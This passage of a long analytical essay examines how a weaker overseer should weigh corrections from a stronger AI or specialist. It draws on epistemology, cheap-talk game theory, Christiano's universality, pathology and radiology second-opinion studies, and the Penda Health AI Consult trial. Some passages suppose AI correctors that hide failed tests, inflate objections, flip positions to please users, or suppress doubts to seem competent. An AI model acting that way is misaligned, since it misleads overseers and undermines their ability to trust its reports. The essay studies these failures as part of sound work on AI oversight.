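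The blogger Scott Alexander argues that on some subjects people should not let arguments move them at all. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to those. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were also convincing but contradicted one another. Most of them had to be false, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts the view of professional archaeologists and ignores arguments against it, however good they sound.

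If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, his ratio is 1 and, as he points out, being convinced should change nothing. He applies this policy mainly to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, although he thinks most people should be slower to act on arguments in general. He read several cranks, which in effect measured how often wrong arguments convinced him. An overseer can do the same by reading critiques that somebody else knows to be false and counting how many are convincing.

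The usual reply is that such a policy also rejects true corrections. The overseer with a 30% error rate received 310 corrections, of which 240 were right, and refusing them all would leave those 240 errors in place. Alexander admits this drawback, and he is glad that some people don't reject arguments this way, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The paper *Preemptive Authority* adds that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject one. For example, a correct report of a security hole that depends on an obscure feature of the file system may sound far-fetched to a rater who has never seen one.

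But an overseer can ignore an argument and still accept the correction. An overseer who gives the argument no weight must judge the correction by how likely it was to be right before the argument was read. That probability was 77% for the first overseer, who should therefore accept (if both kinds of error are equally bad), and 30% for the second, who should refuse. Alexander himself relied on the consensus of archaeologists, which is also a form of deference. His policy is sound for an overseer who knows the corrector's record but can't assess its reasons. Without a record, the earlier probability is little more than a guess, and the overseer does better to look for some part of the critique to check.

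### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the overseer's own reasons once it has good grounds to regard the corrector as an authority. Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. I am justified in this by my own careful judgement that I will do better by believing what the authority believes. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), she says she wants to show that belief on authority can be rational even for people who value thinking for themselves. The rival total evidence view treats the authority's belief as one reason among others, perhaps a very strong one.

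The main argument for replacement is the track record. If someone is right more often than I am, mixing in my own opinion can only make the result less accurate. *Epistemic Authority*, a conference abstract by Constantin and Grundmann that shares its title with Zagzebski's book, adds that an authority has typically already evaluated the evidence I have, and has done it better, so I should stop relying on my own reading of it. This argument is also the best objection to the total evidence view, because people who are poor at judging the evidence will probably be poor at judging when their own view deserves weight. The 90% corrector and the 70% overseer from earlier disagreed on 34 items in 100. If the overseer overrode ten of those corrections on hunches no better than chance, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 84%.

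The best objection to replacing the overseer's judgment with the corrector's is that it discards information, even when the overseer is clearly the weaker party. If a corrector is right 90% of the time overall and its errors are independent of the overseer's, it is right on 95% of the items where the overseer agrees and 79% of those where the overseer disagrees. An overseer who had discarded their own view would estimate 90% in both cases, which is too high whenever they receive a correction, because a correction always involves disagreement. The corrector's answer is still more likely to be right, but an overseer who needs to be 85% sure before accepting "this is safe" would accept it when they should refuse. A defender of replacement could answer that the overseer should rely on the corrector's record in disputes with this overseer, but anyone who uses that record is already taking the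 overseer's own verdict into account.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. He argues that replacement is especially tempting and risky with such systems. Users impressed by a system's record may assume that its answers already take into account whatever they know. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without learning its basis gives up their own reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it. Lange also thinks that AI lacks the hesitation and visible reasoning that help people notice when a human expert is failing. That fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can give reasons at any length, although those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

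He therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

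In every other case the user simply defers, so this is closer to replacement with exceptions than to weighing reasons case by case. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. For an overseer, the fourth situation matters most because it directly answers Constantin and Grundmann's argument. An authority can't have evaluated evidence it has never seen. A rater has such evidence after running the program and watching it fail, but not after merely reading the same code and forming a different impression.

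Lange suggests that the user can give the AI the missing reason and ask it to reassess. This takes little effort and is often sensible, but the answer needs the same scrutiny as any other argument. A model whose training rewarded agreement may back down as readily for a bad reason as for a good one, in which case its change of mind isn't evidence that the reason is good.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, though some medical imaging systems come close. He requires sustained accuracy in a defined domain, continuing checks and some way for users to notice failures. A more capable model does not automatically meet these requirements.

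### Advisers with something to gain

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something different. The adviser sends a message, the listener acts, and the result affects both. The adviser ends up reporting only the range in which the truth lies, and the listener learns more when the two want similar things.

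For example, suppose an overseer must score a program from 0 to 100, all true scores are equally likely, and a model that has access to the true score does best when the overseer's score is ten points above it. If the overseer believed exact reports, the model would add ten to each. The overseer would learn to subtract ten, the model would add more, and exact reports would become worthless. A cruder report would still be useful. Suppose the model can report only "below 30" or "above 30", and the overseer responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the true score is 20, the model's best outcome is 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly reports "below 30". If the true score is exactly 30, the two reports are equally good for the model.

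With a bias of two points, at most five ranges can survive. With ten points, at most two can, and with 25 or more, none can. A corrector whose goal is to have every objection accepted, true or false, falls in this last case, so an overseer learns nothing from its bare assertion that a verdict is wrong.

This result depends on the adviser being able to say anything without penalty and the overseer being unable to verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another line of research, which assumes that advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a model wants its program approved and has run ten tests. It can hide the results but not fake them. If it shows seven passes, an overseer who knows there were ten tests will assume that the other three failed. The model therefore gains by showing every pass and gains nothing by hiding a failure. But an overseer who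 doesn't know how many tests there were can't infer this.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, work out when such scepticism is enough. If the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both which facts matter and what the adviser wants, a single interested adviser may reveal everything, so that a second adds nothing. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition between advisers does not generally make up for it, but it can when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the advisers' welfare. In other settings the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

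A weak overseer is usually the less informed kind of decision-maker, so a second model helps most if it gains from exposing the first. Two models that gain from approval may both leave out the same failed test. The overseer can also be sceptical more easily if it demands evidence that a truthful corrector could readily supply. If a critic claims that a program crashes but gives no input that crashes it, the overseer should treat the omission as a sign that the critic has no such input.

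Rewarding a corrector for looking accurate does not fully solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who wants only to appear well informed and whose reputation depends on both the report and what then happens. Such an expert typically does not want to report truthfully, and can credibly pass on only part of what they know. For example, an expert with weak evidence against the expected answer may look better by endorsing that answer. A corrector trained to look competent could likewise suppress its tentative doubts, which an overseer may want to hear when the stakes are high.

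### An overseer that already knows

An overseer could avoid most of these difficulties by knowing everything the corrector knows. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, tries to define such an overseer in *Towards formalizing universality*. It would be a question-answering system, such as a debate between AIs with a human judge, or a large team of people helped by AI.

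The definition starts by ascribing beliefs to the model in any reasonable way, including beliefs the model never states. For example, a chess program's moves may show that it "believes" a particular line of play wins for black. Christiano then imagines an observer who can learn what both the overseer and the model believe about any quantity. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if the observer's expectation always matches the overseer's estimate. If the overseer's estimate is 10 and the model's is 20, the observer expects 10, whatever else the observer has learned about their beliefs. Christiano calls an overseer universal if it dominates every model in this way, given somewhat more resources than the model has.

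An overseer that already knew whenever the model knew a verdict was wrong would have no need to defer to the model. Any remaining disagreement would give it no reason to change its verdict. An ordinary overseer has to consider corrections because it doesn't always know what the model knows. The larger that gap, the more often a correction will contain something the overseer could not have found by itself.

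The standard is very demanding. A model may rely on a rule that it found by searching through millions of possibilities, even though nobody knows why the rule works. The overseer can't dismiss the rule as unexplained, and if there is good evidence that it works, the overseer has to grasp everything that follows from it. Christiano wrote that none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism, and he called the definition preliminary.

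A universal overseer would not end deference altogether either. The people who rely on the system, represented by the observer in the definition, would still have to trust its answers over their own. The definition requires only that they would trust it, not that it is better informed, because Christiano thought the system's being better informed could not be guaranteed in general. People could therefore be wrongly convinced that an overseer is universal.

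An overseer can still meet the standard on part of a task. The rater who tested the file program had as much information as CriticGPT about the similarly named folder, but less about symbolic links.

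## Second opinions in pathology and radiology

When a patient moves from a local hospital to a specialist centre, a pathologist or radiologist there often reads the slides or scans again. The doctor who made the original diagnosis corresponds to the weaker overseer, and the specialist to the stronger model. Usually the specialist's reading goes straight to the team that plans the treatment, so the original doctor cannot accept or refuse it. Hospital records therefore show what happens when everyone defers to the specialist, but little about how well the original doctors would have told good corrections from bad ones.

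### How often specialists change a diagnosis

The share of diagnoses that change depends heavily on what researchers count as a change. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) counted a changed diagnosis only if it led to a better treatment plan. Of 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for a second opinion on a new cancer diagnosis or a suspicious result, 13 (11%) had such a change. The centre improved the treatment plan in 42 cases in all, including 29 in which its doctors agreed with the original diagnosis. Half of the 42 new plans cut out surgery or reduced it.

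"Better" here means a better predicted outcome. Doctors from the same centre reviewed the cases and were told to estimate how a typical patient would fare, without looking up how this one did. The two reviewers for each cancer agreed almost perfectly, but colleagues who share the same habits would agree even if those habits were wrong. The reviewers also judged that two patients had ended up worse off. One was recommended an inferior course of chemotherapy, and the other bled from the tumour while waiting for the second opinion and needed a transfusion. A check that delays treatment can do harm even when the specialist's eventual advice is sound.

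Lurkin, Ducimetière and colleagues (2010) found a much higher figure in *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review*. They studied new cases of sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue, diagnosed in the Rhône-Alpes region of France in one year. Specialists re-read 366 tumours, and their diagnosis differed from the original in 167 (45.6%). Only 70 of these were complete disagreements, such as a different type of tumour, and in ten the diagnosis changed between benign and malignant. The most common discrepancy was in the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it looks. In many of those cases, the original pathologist had given no grade, and the grades that pathologists did give were generally correct. A missing grade can affect treatment, but adding one does not mean the original diagnosis was wrong.

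Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues pooled 29 studies of second readings of scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Second image interpretations change patient management*. Of 12,676 second readings, 32.2% differed from the original, and 18.6% changed the patient's management. Lysack, Hoy and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, cite much lower discrepancy rates in ordinary practice. The rate was 3% in general radiology, where many scans are normal, and 2% between neuroradiologists at the same level of training, even though 92% of the patients in that study were ill.

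Change rates are high when the patients are seriously ill and the second reader has much more training than the first. But these rates don't show which reader was right, because a specialist who altered reports at random would also have a high change rate.

### How often the change is right

Some studies could check disputed readings against later evidence. The largest, a neuroradiology study by Zan and colleagues, compared original and specialist readings of 4,534 scans. The specialist was more accurate in 84% of the cases that had a reference standard, according to the summary in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018). For MRI of gynaecological cancers, Alves and Cunha (2018), in *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*, cite a corresponding figure of 83% from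 a series of 469 examinations and report 76% for their own patients, who had cancer of the lining of the womb.

Dudley, Hricak and colleagues (2001), in *Shared patient analysis*, studied patients who saw surgeons at four academic centres after being scanned at a community hospital or clinic. Sawan, Rebeiz and colleagues (2017), in *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*, give that study's result as 94% in favour of the specialists. Their own study of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, has the lowest figure of all.

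| Scans | Readings that differed | Disputes in which the specialist was right or more accurate, where someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurological CT and MRI** | 7.7% of 4,534 | 84% |
| **Gynaecological MRI** | 38.6% of 469 | 83% |
| **MRI of womb cancer** | 37.9% of 153 | 76% |
| **Head and neck CT and MRI** | 56.4% of 94 | 94% |
| **Abdominal and pelvic CT and MRI** | 41% of 396 | 94% |
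| **PET/CT of lymphoma** | 36% of 72 | 56% |

The head and neck study by Lysack and colleagues is better known for its finding that the specialist's second opinion was correct 93% of the time, meaning that it gave the right cancer stage for 28 of the 30 patients who had surgery. That figure includes patients on whom both radiologists agreed. The original reports gave the right stage for 12 of the 30. The two radiologists disagreed about 17 patients, and the specialist was right about 16 of them. The specialist's other 12 correct stages were for patients on whom they agreed, which accounts for all 12 that the original radiologist got right. The original radiologist was therefore right about none of the 17, so deferring to the specialist on stage corrected 16 errors and introduced none.

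Stage is a coarse measure, though, and 18 of the 30 patients were at the most advanced stage. Lysack and colleagues also list how far each radiologist thought the cancer had spread to each patient's lymph nodes. The two disagreed about 13 patients. The specialist was right about seven, the original radiologist about three, and neither about the other three. In five of the specialist's six errors, the specialist reported more spread than the pathologist found, although surgeons do not always remove the nodes and the pathologist may have missed some. So the specialist, who never lost a dispute about stage, won only about half of the disputes about lymph nodes. Many of the corrections also filled gaps, as the reviewers could not tell from 14 of the 30 original reports how far the main tumour extended.

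The lymphoma study shows that a reviewer can be right to reject an answer and still replace it with a wrong one. The original readers gave the correct stage for 40 of the 72 patients and the specialists for 56, a difference of 16. Sawan and colleagues report that the specialists were right in 18 of 32 disputes, so the original readers must have been right in two, and both were wrong in the other 12. (Elsewhere they count 26 disputes, which would reduce the 12 to six.) On the larger count, the specialists were right to reject the original stage in 30 of 32 cases but gave the correct stage in only 18, so their objections deserved far more trust than their replacements, as in the earlier example with four possible answers.

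### Why these records favour the specialist

In many studies, researchers treat the specialist's reading as the truth, so the specialist can never be found wrong. The sarcoma experts' agreed diagnosis was final, although molecular tests on 131 of the tumours partly checked it. Geijer and Geijer found that specialists changed reports at a high rate in nearly every study they reviewed, but warn that the rate may be inflated because the specialist was also the reference standard. Even the lymphoma study may not be fully independent. Its reference standard was the stage agreed at a multidisciplinary meeting that considered all the imaging, and the specialist's report may well have influenced that decision.

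Some of the specialists' advantage comes from reading second, because they often have more information than the first reader had. Specialists in the lymphoma study could see the original report. Lysack and colleagues note that second opinions routinely discussed the first report's findings and used clinical information that may have emerged only later.

Another problem is that some disputes are never checked. Alves and Cunha found 58 disputes among their 153 patients but could establish the final diagnosis in only 41, because some patients died, declined surgery or went elsewhere for treatment. The specialist was more accurate in 31 of the 41, or 76%. The figure would be 83% if the specialist was right in all 17 unchecked disputes and 53% if the specialist was wrong in all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the data alone cannot rule them out.

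Verification bias occurs when the cases that get checked differ systematically from the rest. Only 30 of the 94 head and neck patients had surgery, and 63% of those 30 had cancer of the mouth, compared with 26% of the whole group. The hospital usually treated cancers of the middle part of the throat with radiotherapy, which leaves no surgical specimen to compare with the scan.

The bias is worse if the specialist's verdict influences who gets checked. Suppose specialists dispute 100 diagnoses. They consider 50 patients sicker than the original report suggested and are right about 45 of them. They consider the other 50 less sick and are right about 25. Overall, the specialists are right in 70% of disputes. But surgeons operate on all 50 patients in the "sicker" group and only ten in the "less sick" group, and the specialists are right about five of those ten. In the surgical records, the specialists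 are therefore right in 50 of 60 disputes, or 83%.

Researchers also often leave out the cases on which both readers agree, so their comparisons miss any errors the readers share. Alves and Cunha, for example, report how disputes turned out but not how often surgery contradicted the 95 readings on which both radiologists agreed.

Even surgery does not always show which reading of the scan was right. In most of the cases where it supported the original radiologist, the disagreement was about how far the tumour had grown into the womb or cervix. Alves and Cunha suggest that some of these tumours grew to match the original report during the wait for surgery, which could last four months. That is possible, but growth during the wait could equally have made a mistaken specialist look right.

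Specialists still came out ahead in every one of these series, in some by a wide margin, so it remains implausible that the original readers were usually right. An original reader who knows nothing else about a dispute should defer to the specialist. But the records can't supply a reliable number to put into the cost threshold. For example, an overseer who needs to be 80% sure before accepting a correction could not tell from the womb cancer study whether specialists meet that standard.

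### Three readings of the same slide

Researchers can avoid partial verification by giving every case a reference answer in advance. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues did this in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019), using 240 skin biopsies that ranged from ordinary moles to melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells. Three experienced pathologists read each slide independently, then agreed on a reference diagnosis in one of five classes of increasing severity. Another 187 pathologists each read 48 of the slides without seeing anyone else's opinion.

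No one in the study actually gave a second opinion. The researchers simulated second opinions by combining readings that they already had. They took every possible ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, which came to 11.6 million combinations, and applied this rule to each:

1. If the first two pathologists agree, their diagnosis stands.
2. If they disagree, a third pathologist's reading is added, and the diagnosis that two of the three share stands.
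3. If all three differ, the diagnosis of middle severity stands.

The outcome is always the middle of the three readings. For example, classes II, IV and IV give class IV, and classes II, IV and III give class III. The table shows how often the outcome differed from the reference diagnosis.

| Reference diagnosis | One pathologist | Second opinions on every case | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
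| **I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole** | 7.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| **II: moderately abnormal mole** | 75.3% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| **III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the surface layer** | 59.6% | 57.1% | 41.8% |
| **IV: thin invasive melanoma** | 57.2% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| **V: thicker invasive melanoma** | 27.9% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| **All 240 cases** | 47.9% | 44.8% | 36.7% |

The researchers deliberately included many difficult lesions, so error rates in ordinary practice are lower, and the comparison between columns is more useful than the rates themselves. The gain from a second opinion on every case is small, and it came entirely from fewer diagnoses that were too severe, which halved from 6.3% to 3.1%. The share that were too mild barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%.

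Taking the middle of three readings removes an error that only one pathologist makes. If most pathologists underrate the same lesion, they outvote the one who sees it correctly. Thick melanoma makes this easy to test because it is the most severe class, so a pathologist can err only by underrating it. A single pathologist did so 27.9% of the time. If the three pathologists' errors had been independent, at least two would have been wrong in about 19% of cases. The actual figure was 26.0%, so the same slides must have misled many of the pathologists.

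Second opinions improved agreement more than accuracy. Two pathologists each reading the same slide alone gave the same diagnosis 54.8% of the time, while two simulated diagnoses with second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. Agreement therefore rose by 9.5 percentage points, but the error rate fell by only 3.1 points. A laboratory that monitored only agreement would greatly overestimate how much second opinions had helped.

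Other ways of combining readings lead to different mistakes. In screening, a case often counts as positive if either reader finds something, which means accepting every correction from negative to positive and rejecting every correction from positive to negative. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of breast MRI in which a second reader raised the share of cancers detected from 80% to 91% but lowered the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 88% to 81%. The rule makes sense if missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

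### What the first pathologist's vote adds

Of the 187 pathologists, 74 were specialists with certification or advanced training in skin pathology, and the other 113 were general pathologists. Piepkorn and colleagues could therefore vary who read the slide first and who gave the later opinions.

| Who reads the slide | Wrong | Too severe | Too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One general pathologist** | 52.8% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
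| **Three general pathologists** | 50.1% | 2.9% | 47.1% |
| **Two general pathologists, with a specialist if they disagree** | 46.0% | 3.0% | 43.0% |
| **A general pathologist, then specialists** | 40.7% | 3.3% | 37.4% |
| **One specialist** | 40.5% | 6.5% | 34.0% |
| **Three specialists** | 36.7% | 3.8% | 33.0% |

General pathologists benefited greatly from consulting specialists but little from consulting other general pathologists. However, a general pathologist backed by up to two specialists was wrong about as often (40.7%) as one specialist working alone (40.5%). Sending the slide straight to a specialist would have led to about as many errors and saved the general pathologist's time.

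The combining rule explains why. If two specialists agree, they outvote the general pathologist, whose reading can therefore affect the outcome only when the specialists disagree. If a coin toss between the two specialists settled those disagreements instead, the result would be wrong exactly as often as a single specialist, or 40.5% of the time. The general pathologist's vote was therefore no better than a coin toss at breaking ties, within the precision of the study. A third specialist's vote lowered the error rate to 36.7%.

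The vote did change which errors remained. Compared with a single specialist, the combination with the general pathologist made about half as many diagnoses that were too severe and 3.4 percentage points more that were too mild. So when specialists disagreed, the general pathologist tended to side with the milder reading. A patient who mainly fears a missed melanoma would do better with the specialist alone, while one who mainly wants to avoid needless surgery might prefer the combination.

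A weaker overseer who has an equal vote with two stronger models may likewise add nothing to their accuracy. However, the simulation tested only this crude way of using a weaker opinion. It gave the general pathologist the same weight on every slide, regardless of how sure they were or why they disagreed. A general pathologist who spoke up only with a good reason might well have improved accuracy.

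### Which cases to send for review

Specialists can't re-read everything, so hospitals could let the first pathologist decide which cases need a second opinion. In the skin study, pathologists said they would want one for 43.4% of their readings. Getting second opinions for only those readings cut the error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, compared with 44.8% when every reading got one. Fewer than half of the reviews therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit, though the difference between the two policies is too small for the study to measure precisely.

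The French sarcoma study found a similar pattern in real referrals. The experts completely disagreed with the original diagnosis in 70 of the 366 tumours. The original pathologists had asked for an expert opinion on 188 tumours, including 53 of those 70. Their doubts were well placed, but the experts also completely disagreed with the diagnosis in 17 of the other 178 tumours, or almost one in ten.

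In the skin simulation, getting second opinions only on initial diagnoses of thick melanoma, the most severe category, raised the share of thick melanomas that ended up with too mild a diagnosis from 27.9% to 33.6%. Reviewing only the most severe diagnoses is a more obvious policy because they lead to the most drastic treatment.

A count of 1,000 thick melanomas shows why. The first pathologist recognises 721 and underrates 279. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction from the rates Piepkorn and colleagues report.

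| | Right diagnoses lost | Wrong diagnoses repaired | Thick melanomas missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No second opinions** | 0 | 0 | 279 |
| **Second opinions only on diagnoses of thick melanoma** | 57 | 0 | 336 |
| **Second opinions on every case** | 57 | 76 | 260 |

Under the selective policy, the 279 thick melanomas that the first pathologist underrated get no second opinion. The 721 diagnosed correctly do get one, and in 57 of those cases two other pathologists outvote the correct diagnosis. Reviewing every case overturns the same 57 correct diagnoses but also fixes 76 of the 279 errors. Of the two effects of deference in the four-outcome table, correcting errors and overturning correct answers, the selective policy leaves these patients with only the second.

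When review was extended to initial diagnoses of thin melanoma, the share of thin melanomas with too mild a diagnosis rose from 48.1% to 57.4%. Yet laboratory rules tend to require more review of serious diagnoses than of benign ones. The pathologists said that their laboratories' policies would require a second opinion for 47.8% of the slides they diagnosed as thick melanoma and only 10.5% of those they diagnosed as benign.

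Reviewing only diagnoses of thick melanoma did cut the share of thin melanomas with too severe a diagnosis from 9.1% to 3.4%, which may have spared some patients extra tests or drug treatment. Overall errors were practically unchanged, at 48.0%, because the policy made overly severe diagnoses less common but overly mild ones more common. A laboratory that wants to miss fewer melanomas has to send some of its reassuring diagnoses for review as well. Similarly, if a stronger model reviews only the AI agent actions that an overseer blocks, its corrections can remove false alarms but can't catch unsafe actions that the overseer approved.

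### The breast biopsy simulation

Many of the same researchers had earlier used this method on breast tissue, with better results. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) combined the readings of 115 pathologists, who each read 60 of 240 biopsies. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still inside the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Second opinions on every case cut errors from 24.7% to 18.1%. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and those that were too mild fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

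Errors thus fell by about 27%, compared with 6% in the skin study. Geijer and Geijer describe a 1978 study of chest X-rays in which a third independent reading, used in the same way, cut errors by 37%. Voting probably helped more in the breast study than in the skin study because it works best when each reader is usually right and the readers make mistakes on different cases. Individual pathologists were right about three quarters of the breast biopsies but only about half of the skin biopsies.

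The benefit of selective review again depended on which cases the hospital selected. Getting second opinions only when the first pathologist wanted one or policy required one reduced the error rate to 19.2%, close to the result for reviewing every case. Reviewing only diagnoses of invasive cancer reduced it to 23.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Without a second opinion, pathologists misclassified only 3.9% of invasive cancers, so there were few errors to correct. Still, about two thirds of US pathology laboratories have policies on second opinions, and most of those policies require them for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Elmore and colleagues caution that such reviews have value despite this finding, because the treatment is serious enough to justify extra certainty.

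Second opinions also improved accuracy on the biopsies that the first pathologist had not considered difficult, though by less. Even experienced pathologists benefited from the opinions of equally experienced colleagues. Among those who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, second opinions from such colleagues reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.3%, the lowest in the study.

Atypia remained the hardest category. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of these biopsies, and no strategy reduced that below 34%. Part of the improvement may come from the combining rule, which takes the middle diagnosis. In 12% of the combinations for atypia, all three pathologists gave different diagnoses, and the middle one was probably atypia in most of these because atypia lies between benign tissue and cancer. The rule then gives the reference diagnosis even though two of the three pathologists missed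 it. This could account for up to eight percentage points of the improvement, since one pathologist picked at random from such a trio would be right a third of the time. An overseer who has to answer yes or no would not get this gain, because there is no middle category.

### What the simulations could not settle

In both simulations, each pathologist worked from a single slide without knowing anyone else's diagnosis. A real consultant usually knows the original diagnosis and may have more slides. Knowing the diagnosis could make the consultant more likely to repeat the first pathologist's mistake, or it could draw attention to the disputed feature. Elmore and colleagues recommend studying which happens. In an earlier survey, about half of the pathologists said they typically hid their diagnosis from the colleague they consulted.

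Nobody in the simulations gave reasons or tried to persuade anyone. The results show what different voting rules would achieve, whereas a doctor who receives an AI alert in a clinic sees the objection and decides how to respond.

The reference diagnoses are also opinions. Seeing which patients later became ill can't reliably check them because, as Elmore and colleagues point out, removing and treating a lesion changes what happens next. Their breast study therefore relied on three experienced breast pathologists, and the skin study relied on three of its own authors. This matters because the skin pathologists' errors ran strongly in one direction. Severely abnormal moles and surface melanomas are in the middle of five severity classes, yet single pathologists rated 54.1% of them too mild and only 5.5% too severe. The pathologists may have overlooked signs of danger, or the three experts may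 have drawn the line between classes at a lower level of abnormality. In the second case, some of the "errors" are differences of convention, and specialists might score better partly because their training taught them the experts' conventions.

Piepkorn and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. Pathologists judge features such as a lesion's size, its symmetry and the appearance of its cells, which vary more or less continuously, with no objective boundary between classes. Even three specialists differed from the reference diagnosis on 65.0% of moderately abnormal moles and 38.5% of thin melanomas. When two readers disagree because they draw an arbitrary line in different places, there may be no more accurate corrector. Piepkorn and colleagues suggest dropping distinctions that make no clinical difference, as the World Health Organization did when it merged mildly abnormal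 moles with ordinary ones.

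## Field trials of AI that corrects professionals

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, use a program called AI Consult during ordinary visits. It checks their notes as they type and flags likely mistakes, and the clinicians must decide whether to accept its corrections. Most are clinical officers, who train for about three years and treat patients of all ages, often without a specialist to consult.

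### How AI Consult objects

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the procedure. The electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. When a clinician finishes one field and moves on, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT‑4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

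- Green appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they may leave the notes as they are.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added it. This correction was easy to check because the blood count was already in the notes, but other corrections require a new examination. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, was about to send a four-month-old boy home with a cold when a yellow alert about his fast pulse advised her to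 check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Timing affects whether clinicians can act on a correction. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version that ran only when the clinician clicked a button reached just 60% of visits.

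### Alert thresholds and alert fatigue

The designers also had to choose an alert threshold, which is how likely or serious a problem must be before the program interrupts. A low threshold catches more errors but produces more false and trivial alerts. People who see too many of these start dismissing alerts without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue.

A more lenient alert threshold can therefore lead clinicians to fix fewer errors. Suppose 100 visits contain 20 serious errors. With a strict threshold, the program raises 20 alerts, 14 of them correct. With a lenient one, it raises 60 alerts, 18 of them correct. Suppose also that clinicians fix every real error they read about. If they read 90% of the alerts under the strict threshold, they fix about 13 errors, but if they read only half under the lenient one, they fix nine.

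Penda set its thresholds by giving the model written examples of each alert colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the program from recommending tests that its clinics do not offer. Because of a fault in an early version, acknowledging a red alert set off another check of unfinished notes, which could produce a string of pointless pop-ups.

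A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate it because the scans differed too much from earlier data.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, AI Consult ran silently so that researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but the visits in its tables add up to 39,579, probably because somebody swapped two digits. To estimate error rates, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

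In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, and 10% fewer errors in choosing tests. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. An overseer who makes errors this often has much to gain from even a mediocre corrector.

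But the physicians rated notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians recorded rather than in what they did. The ratings were also noisy. Agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random noise like this would tend to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one.

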